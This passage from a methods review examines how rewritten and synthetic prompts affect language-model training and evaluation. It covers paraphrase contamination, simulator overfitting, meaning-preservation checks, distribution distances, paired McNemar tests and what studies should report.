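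According to Nathawani, the 25/75 split worked best in internal tests. The post includes no scores for models trained with and without the varied instructions, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Several rounds of synthetic prompts

A developer can also have a model write new prompts, train the model on them, and use the improved model to write more. Researchers have worried that this leads to model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety in the original human data.

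*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models over five rounds of tuning. The researchers kept the human data throughout, restarted from the same base model each round, and had a stronger outside model check the answers. These precautions should prevent a severe collapse, and none occurred. But adding generic synthetic prompts gave worse results than using the human data alone. Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks was 43.5% before training, 44.6% with human data, and 43.9% with human data plus prompts the model wrote using Self-Instruct, a standard method. The pattern was the same for the other four models.

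The average also hid changes in particular skills. On maths problems, Llama 3 8B improved at some things it already did well, such as questions about money, and got worse at weak areas such as algebra. This is probably because a model that generates its own exercises without guidance produces more of the kind it can already solve. The skill estimates are rough because another model labelled the skills each problem requires.

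Luo and colleagues got better results by finding the skills a model lacked and generating prompts for those skills. They also made unlikely words more common in the new prompts, and kept prompts on which the model's plausible answers disagreed moderately. This raised Llama 3 8B's score to 45.2%. The score fell to 43.2% without the focus on weak skills, but only to 44.9% without the unlikely words, so variety seems less important here than choosing the right prompts. These differences are small. The models in this study also wrote new prompts, so rewriting human ones might do less harm.

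### When the same rewriter writes the test

Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of both real and rewritten prompts. After training on rewritten prompts, it correctly answers 85% of new rewritten prompts and 71% of real ones, mostly because it has become familiar with the rewriter's style. A developer who tests only on rewritten prompts will report a gain of 15 points, although accuracy on real prompts rose by only one point.

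When a model wrote both the training and test prompts, improvement on the test may not carry over to real users' prompts, even if no prompt appears in both sets. *CASTLE* (2026) trained search models on model-written queries and tested them on a held-out tenth of the same collection. Real users' queries were terser than the ones in that collection.

Simulated users cause a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent can learn what makes a particular simulator respond well. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a very predictable simulator earned higher rewards and earned them sooner than one trained with a more varied simulator. The first agent's performance got worse when other models played the user, which suggests that it had learned the simulator's quirks. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested agents with nine user models not used in their training. Agents trained with its purpose-built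 simulator, which learned from human conversations, did better with all nine than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulator. This is a much better test, but the nine users were still models, and as Zhou and colleagues point out, success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator.

Using a rewriter from another company for the test may not be enough, because language models write in similar ways. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua found that Qwen3-8B could predict GPT-4o mini's replies to Reddit posts about as easily as its own, while human replies were harder to predict and much more varied. They also trained models by reinforcement learning on 10,000 replies, either synthetic or real, rewarding them for resembling the reference reply. The reward rose steadily on synthetic replies but barely changed on real ones. Style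 may not explain the whole gap, because people react to a post in so many ways that any single reply is hard to guess.

A shared origin doesn't always distort a test. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) checked whether GPT-4.1 had an advantage on scenarios it had written, and reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored best both on those scenarios and on a set written by another model. GPT-4.1 might still have had an advantage too small to put it first. The check also didn't involve a model trained on the generator's prompts, where the risk is greater.

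### Rephrased test questions in the training data

Rewriting can also hide test questions in the training data. Developers usually look for such contamination by searching for text that appears in both the test and the training data, such as a run of 13 words. A paraphrased question can keep its meaning without sharing such a run with the original.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) deliberately had a model rephrase test questions until a text-matching check no longer caught them, then trained small models on the results. Llama 2 7B's score on MMLU rose from 45.3% to 88.5%, though this was an extreme case because training went through the rephrased test 16 times. They also found apparently accidental rephrasings of 12.8% of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, in a training set that GPT-3.5 had written.

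More recently, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic amount of contamination in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that teach the solution to a test question in different words, and found at least one for every question in MBPP, another coding benchmark. Standard checks removed very few of these duplicates, and the best one removed only 6.5% of those found for a third coding benchmark.

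Researchers took half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and had a model write four variants of each. They added the resulting 500 variants to a training set of 10,000 examples, a rate based on what they had found in Olmo's data. Three models trained on this set were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the other half of the benchmark than after training without the variants. Deleting the questions that had been rewritten from the test would therefore not stop the variants from inflating scores.

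Some of this gain may be real skill. Training on rewritten MBPP questions also raised the HumanEval score from 55% to 67%. After training on rewritten MuSR questions, Olmo's score on a related benchmark stayed flat, but it was close to guessing there, so a real improvement might not have shown up. Part of the gap for Olmo also arose because the model trained without the variants got worse. The effect depends on the benchmark. Training on paraphrased logic puzzles barely changed accuracy on ZebraLogic, and training on puzzles that were paraphrased, shuffled and moved to new subjects lowered it by more than eight points.

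If a developer's original prompts include a test question word for word, a text-matching check will catch it before rewriting but may miss it afterwards.

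## How should rewritten prompts be checked and the results reported?

Scores on original and rewritten prompts can differ because of the requested style, other changes the rewriter tends to make, or a change in the task itself. Comparing the two sets alone can't separate these causes, so researchers also need a control set, a check that each rewrite keeps the original task, and a record of what their filters removed.

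### Four sets of prompts

A full design uses the original prompts, neutral paraphrases of them, rewrites in the intended style, and, where they exist, real prompts that people wrote in that style.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Originals with a second run of the originals | Random variation in the target model's answers |
| Originals with neutral paraphrases | The effect of any rewording by this rewriter |
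| Neutral paraphrases with styled rewrites | The effect of the style, if the meaning stayed the same |
| Styled rewrites with real prompts | How well the rewrites stand in for real use |

Running the original prompts a second time takes little compute but is easy to forget. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in the first run and 8 in the second. Its verdict changed on seven items, even though the totals were nearly the same. If the second run had used rewritten prompts, a reader could easily have attributed those seven changes to the new wording.

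To serve as a control, neutral paraphrases should be written with the same instruction as the styled ones, minus the style. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) comes close. Both of its instructions ask for different wording, natural language and an unchanged meaning, and the styled one adds a tone. However, only the neutral one includes a tip about sentence structure.

A neutral paraphrase also has its own style. Truong and colleagues used Standard American English for their control, which suits benchmark passages but would make a hurried chat message more formal. If the original prompts are casual, researchers should measure whether the neutral paraphrases are casual too. If the paraphrases are more formal, comparing them with casual rewrites will exaggerate the effect of making a prompt casual.

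The comparison with real prompts is the weakest of the four, because real prompts don't come in matched pairs with the rewrites. People who write casually may also ask about different things. Comparing scores within the same topic and type of request helps, but some differences will remain. Real prompts also go out of date. In the WildChat samples that Seegmiller and Preum read, later prompts tended to be longer and have more formatting instructions than earlier ones.

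### What has to stay the same

Suppose the original prompt is "My brother lent me his car and I got a parking ticket. Who has to pay it?" and the reference answer is "your brother, as the registered owner". Each rewrite in this table sounds natural but fails a different check.

| Check | Rewrite that fails | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking? | I lent my brother my car and he got a parking ticket. Who has to pay it? | The speaker is now the owner. |
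| What is the request? | My brother lent me his car and I got a parking ticket. How do I get out of paying? | The user now wants to avoid paying. |
| Which facts does it give? | My brother lent me his car and I got a speeding ticket. Who has to pay it? | Different rules may apply to speeding. |
| Does the reference answer still fit? | My brother lent me his car and I got a parking ticket. Yes or no, do I have to pay it? | The stored answer is a person, not yes or no. |

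If researchers rewrite prompts to add context, some of the facts will change by design. They then need a new reference answer for each rewrite, and they can't describe the result as an effect of style.

### What each kind of check misses

Many pipelines check rewrites by embedding similarity because it is fast. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the check accepts a rewrite if its numbers are close enough to the original's. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested one such check from a working system on 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction, and it caught none of them. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the similarity was 0.96, far above the cutoff of 0.60.

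A stricter cutoff would barely have helped, because the broken instructions scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Reversing an instruction often takes one word, while a good paraphrase changes most of the words, so a measure that mainly tracks wording can rate the reversal as closer to the original. Some other embedding models did much better when Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, but rewrites in a real pipeline aren't matched this way.

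Entailment checks need to run in both directions, since a rewrite with invented details can still imply everything in the original. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) therefore requires an entailment score above 0.75 each way. It also has two judge models confirm that the questions are equivalent, and uses a different model to write the paraphrases.

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, compared several checks on the same rewrites:

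1. GPT-4o mini rewrote 200 medical exam questions in ten ways each, with instructions not to change facts such as doses, negations or the side of the body.
2. Three entailment models compared each of the 2,000 rewrites with its original in both directions. If at least two approved, the rewrite passed, and 1,776 did.
3. Two judge models and a clinician reviewed those 1,776 separately. The judges rejected 23 and the clinician 15.
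4. The clinician looked again at the judges' 23 rejections and reinstated eight.

The final counts imply that the judges had caught all 15 rewrites that the clinician rejected. The entailment check's contribution is less clear. The clinician accepted 99% of the rewrites that passed it, but perhaps nearly all 2,000 were already good. Nobody reviewed the 224 that failed, so we don't know how many were good. In the small test by Frias, an entailment model did little better than chance on instructions from a separate source.

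Entailment checks also deal mainly with statements, but a prompt is usually a request, so a rewrite can pass the check and still ask for something different. The parking-ticket rewrite that asks how to avoid paying keeps every stated fact, and the rewrites by Xiong and colleagues that turned role-play into advice mostly do too.

A judge model can check the request as well as the facts, but it may miss a small change among many harmless ones. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one misleading edit in each of 80 passages, such as changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four judge models then assessed whether each passage still had the same meaning. They were tested with the edit alone, with the same edited sentence inside a full rewrite, and with that rewrite plus a checklist of things to look at, such as certainty, frequency, negation and cause. The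 table shows how often they wrongly judged the meaning unchanged.

| Judge model | Edit alone | Inside a rewrite | Inside a rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

In one case, DeepSeek detected that "often" had become "always" but classified the shift as minor and approved the passage. The judge's standard was therefore part of the problem, and a checklist can fix that. Kaliutau found possible extra shifts in 20 of the 24 rewrites reviewed, so many of them had probably changed other claims too, giving the judges more reasons to reject them.

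A model using the checklist may also reject good rewrites. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of the 77 harmless versions in this test. Those versions changed only a heading, so the study doesn't show how a model using the checklist would judge a faithful paraphrase of a whole passage.

Human reviewers are the best available standard for unusual cases, but they are slow, and they can miss a change of task if they check only whether the rewrite kept the user's intent. They should answer each of the four questions, about speaker, request, facts and reference answer, separately and without knowing how the target model responded.

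Before relying on these checks, researchers can plant errors and count how many the checks miss. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists useful kinds of errors, including negations, descriptions attached to the wrong thing, and swapped roles ("I owe my landlord" for "my landlord owes me"). The planted errors should appear inside full rewrites, because the judges did worst on those.

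Researchers can report results with and without the rewrites that two checkers disagree about. The two models in Truong and colleagues' entailment filter agreed on about 85% of cases. Adding the disputed rewrites back usually lowered the target models' scores, either because those rewrites were harder to understand or because they had lost information.

### Measuring the distance between two sets

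Even if every rewrite keeps the original prompt's meaning, the set as a whole may not resemble real prompts. A good start is to compare the rewritten and real prompts on simple counts, such as words per prompt, spelling errors, question marks and the share of prompts with fewer than four words. These counts are easy to interpret and show what to fix.

A classifier can find differences between original and rewritten prompts that nobody thought to count. Researchers train it on part of both sets and test whether it can tell which of the remaining prompts were rewritten. If the test contains equal numbers of originals and rewrites, 50% accuracy means the classifier found no usable difference. Each original and its rewrite should be kept together, in either the training or the test part, because a classifier that has memorised the original's topic may mislabel the rewrite.

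In *Measuring the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) studied conversations from 24 user simulators. A language model described how each user behaved, for instance how they made requests and reacted to answers. A simple classifier used these descriptions to recognise simulated users with 91% to 99.6% accuracy.

Even if a classifier can accurately tell rewritten prompts from originals, the difference it detects may not matter. It could score 99% because the rewriter ends every prompt with a full stop, which the target model may ignore. Researchers can remove the most obvious cue, retrain the classifier, and check whether it can still tell the two apart.

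Mehri and colleagues also grouped similar behaviours into clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each one. Write $P(c)$ for the share of real users in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ for the share of simulated ones. A standard measure of the gap is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_c P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

This measure is large when the simulator rarely does something that real users often do. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ makes it large when the simulator often does something that real users rarely do. Gemini 3.1 Pro had both problems on coding tasks. It failed to reproduce the terse, commanding style of many real users, and it added thanks and greetings.

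A distance is hard to interpret without a baseline. On a related measure that combines both directions, two groups of real users with similar coding tasks were 0.028 apart, while the closest simulator was 0.246 from real users. The result also depends on which text is compared. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, all the simulators looked close to real users, because simulated and real users were discussing the same subjects. Rewrites also share their originals' subjects, so a general text comparison could easily miss a large change in style.

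Variety should be measured separately. Truong and colleagues measured the share of short word sequences that don't repeat and the average similarity between prompts in the same set. To compare sets of equal size, they drew one rewrite per original and repeated the draw 25 times. By both measures, the persona rewrites were more varied than the benchmark. That may be because each persona came with a different instruction, whereas most rewriters apply one instruction to every prompt.

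MAUVE, the similarity measure that Seegmiller and Preum used on WildChat, reflects both averages and variety on a scale from 0 to 1. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) explains that a set can't score well by imitating only the most typical human messages, because the rest of the human set would have no counterpart. But the score is very sensitive to length. In *GEMCo* (2026), which studies substitutes for confidential counselling chats, two random halves of the real data scored 0.94 when compared with each other, while the shorter messages scored 0.06 against the longer ones. Scores also rise with sample size. Researchers should therefore compare sets of equal size and repeat the comparison with lengths matched.

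### Why matching averages is not enough

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* introduced a framework called realsim that puts several of these measures together. It starts from 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, ranging from cybersecurity to song writing:

1. A model summarises what the user was trying to do in each conversation.
2. A user simulator gets this summary and talks to a chatbot about the same task.
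3. Language models and simpler software label both conversations on eight dimensions, including length, errors, emotion, feedback and personal details.
4. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* then compares the full distributions, and checks whether simulated users vary from subject to subject as real ones do.

For counts such as the number of turns, realsim uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the values in one set would have to change to match the other. Suppose three real conversations have 4, 7 and 10 turns, and three simulated ones have 7 each. Both sets average 7 turns, but two of the simulated counts would have to change by 3, so the distance is (3 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 2.

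The same thing happens in the framework's results. The "informed" version of GPT-5.2 had a persona suited to the task, such as someone newly diagnosed with diabetes, while the "generic" version's persona was just a human user. UserLM-8B is the small model trained on real users' messages.

| Per conversation | Real users | GPT-5.2, informed | GPT-5.2, generic | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 7.01 | 7.01 | 5.03 | 7.43 |
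| Distance from real turns | – | 1.23 | 1.98 | 1.52 |
| Average errors | 9.17 | 6.52 | 9.91 | 10.77 |
| Distance from real errors | – | 3.05 | 4.02 | 1.87 |
| Average words | 150 | 2,102 | 659 | 90 |

The informed GPT-5.2 matched the average number of turns exactly, but it wrote 14 times as many words as real users. It also didn't have longer conversations on the subjects where real users did. The correlation across subjects was −0.28, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only 16 subjects.

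The error counts are an even clearer example. The generic GPT-5.2 was closer than UserLM-8B to the real average, but more than twice as far from the real distribution. It probably made too many errors in some conversations and too few in others. A test set with that pattern would have the right number of errors overall but spread them wrongly across conversations.

Reading simulated conversations one at a time would not reveal such patterns, because each could be plausible on its own. The realism win rate used for safety tests has the same limitation, since an auditor could write 100 convincing conversations that all feature the same kind of user.

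Language models supply several of the framework's labels, and the researchers' check of those labels included very few examples of rare behaviour such as explicit criticism of the chatbot. The published distances lack a baseline from comparing real users with each other, so it's hard to say whether 1.23 turns is a large distance. UserLM-8B has an advantage because its training data came from WildChat, which also supplied some of the real conversations.

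Simulated users should resemble real ones so that chatbots get similar ratings with both. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested the match in ratings separately, after collecting 909 conversations between people and nine chatbots. Giving the simulator a profile of each user raised the correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. The profiles came from the same real conversations that the simulator was imitating, so results for new users might be worse.

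### A paired example with 400 prompts

Suppose researchers want to know whether a casual style makes a model comply with more borderline requests. They have 400 originals, a neutral paraphrase of each, and a casual rewrite of each. They count the prompts on which the model's answer changes:

| Compared with the originals | Refusal to compliance | Compliance to refusal | Net change | McNemar statistic |
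|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual rewrites | 60 | 30 | +7.5 points | 10 |
| Neutral paraphrases | 45 | 30 | +3.75 points | 3 |

McNemar's test is suited to this design because every prompt appears in each set. It ignores the prompts whose answers stayed the same and looks at whether the changes go more in one direction than the other. With $b$ changes one way and $c$ the other, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

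The formula gives 30² / 90 = 10 for the casual rewrites and 15² / 75 = 3 for the neutral paraphrases. Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this formula, while *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a corrected version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. The correction would lower the results to 9.3 and 2.6, so researchers should say which version they used.

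Without the neutral paraphrases, the researchers would attribute the whole 7.5-point rise in compliance to the casual style. Their best estimate using the paraphrases is that rewording alone causes half of the rise and the style causes the other 3.75 points.

It is tempting to conclude that style matters because the casual result is significant and the neutral one is not. But neither test compares the casual rewrites with the neutral paraphrases. The result of that comparison depends on whether the same prompts changed in both sets, which the table doesn't show:

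| Overlap between the changes | Only the casual version gets compliance | Only the neutral version gets compliance | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| None | 90 | 75 | 1.4 |

In both cases the casual rewrites get 15 more compliant answers, or 3.75 points. This is strong evidence for an effect of style if the overlap is as large as possible, but it could easily be chance if there is no overlap. The researchers have to compare the two rewritten sets prompt by prompt to find out which is true.

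Running the original prompts a second time would help interpret the 30 answers that changed from compliance to refusal. If about 30 answers change in each direction when the wording stays the same, there is no reason to think the casual style caused those refusals.

Some studies produce several rewrites of each original prompt. These rewrites are not independent evidence, because they share the same request. Researchers can calculate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the originals, keeping each one together with all its rewrites. They should also choose the main comparison in advance. *FutureBench* (2026), for example, names one primary test and labels its other prompt comparisons exploratory.

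### Selection can create an effect

Many pipelines produce several candidate rewrites and keep the best. This is reasonable if the selection uses only the text, but it makes the selection part of what is being tested, as with the best-of-seven selection by Xiong and colleagues. Testing a randomly chosen candidate as well shows how much of the effect comes from the selection.

Selecting rewrites by the target model's answers is much riskier. Suppose a model complies with a request 30% of the time, regardless of wording. Researchers who try seven rewrites will find at least one that gets compliance 92% of the time (1 − 0.7⁷). If they keep those successful rewrites, send them again and score only the new answers, compliance falls back to 30%.

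Dropping prompts can also change a score. Suppose a target model refuses 120 of 400 originals, or 30%. The rewriter won't rewrite 40 of the most harmful prompts, and the target model had refused 36 of those. If every other answer stays the same, the target model refuses 84 of the 360 rewrites, or 23.3%. The refusal rate has fallen by almost seven points, though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Comparing the same 360 prompts in every set removes this error, but the result then excludes those 40 harmful prompts.

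Meaning checks can have a similar effect, because rewrites of easy questions are more likely to pass. Truong and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the original questions into ten levels of difficulty, based on how well the ten target models did on them. They then weighted the rewrites that passed so that each level counted as much as it had in the original benchmark. This works only if the prompts that remain at each level resemble those that dropped out.

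Length limits are another kind of selection. The developers of UserLM-8B recommend regenerating any message with fewer than 3 or more than 25 words, and realsim followed this advice. The limit removes very short replies and long explanations, both of which real people write. It probably helps explain why UserLM-8B used only 90 words per conversation.

Failed calls and unreadable answers can also affect the results. Kaliutau had no usable result for 36 of 960 judgments, and recalculated the effects with those filled in as unfavourably as possible. Every effect kept its direction, so the missing results can't explain the findings.

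### What to publish

Other researchers can check most of these problems themselves if a study includes:

- **The instructions** for the rewriter, the neutral paraphrases and the judge models, along with any filter and its cutoff.
- **The rewriter's exact version**, the date, the settings, and the number of candidates per prompt. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name.
- **The rejected items**, with the reason for each rejection and the target model's answer to the original.
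- **The paired results** for every prompt in every set, including changes in both directions. The Ukrainian grammar study released its raw scores for each pair and all 19 models, so anyone can recalculate its results without running a model.
- **Examples** of originals next to their rewrites, chosen at random, plus some that the checks wrongly approved.
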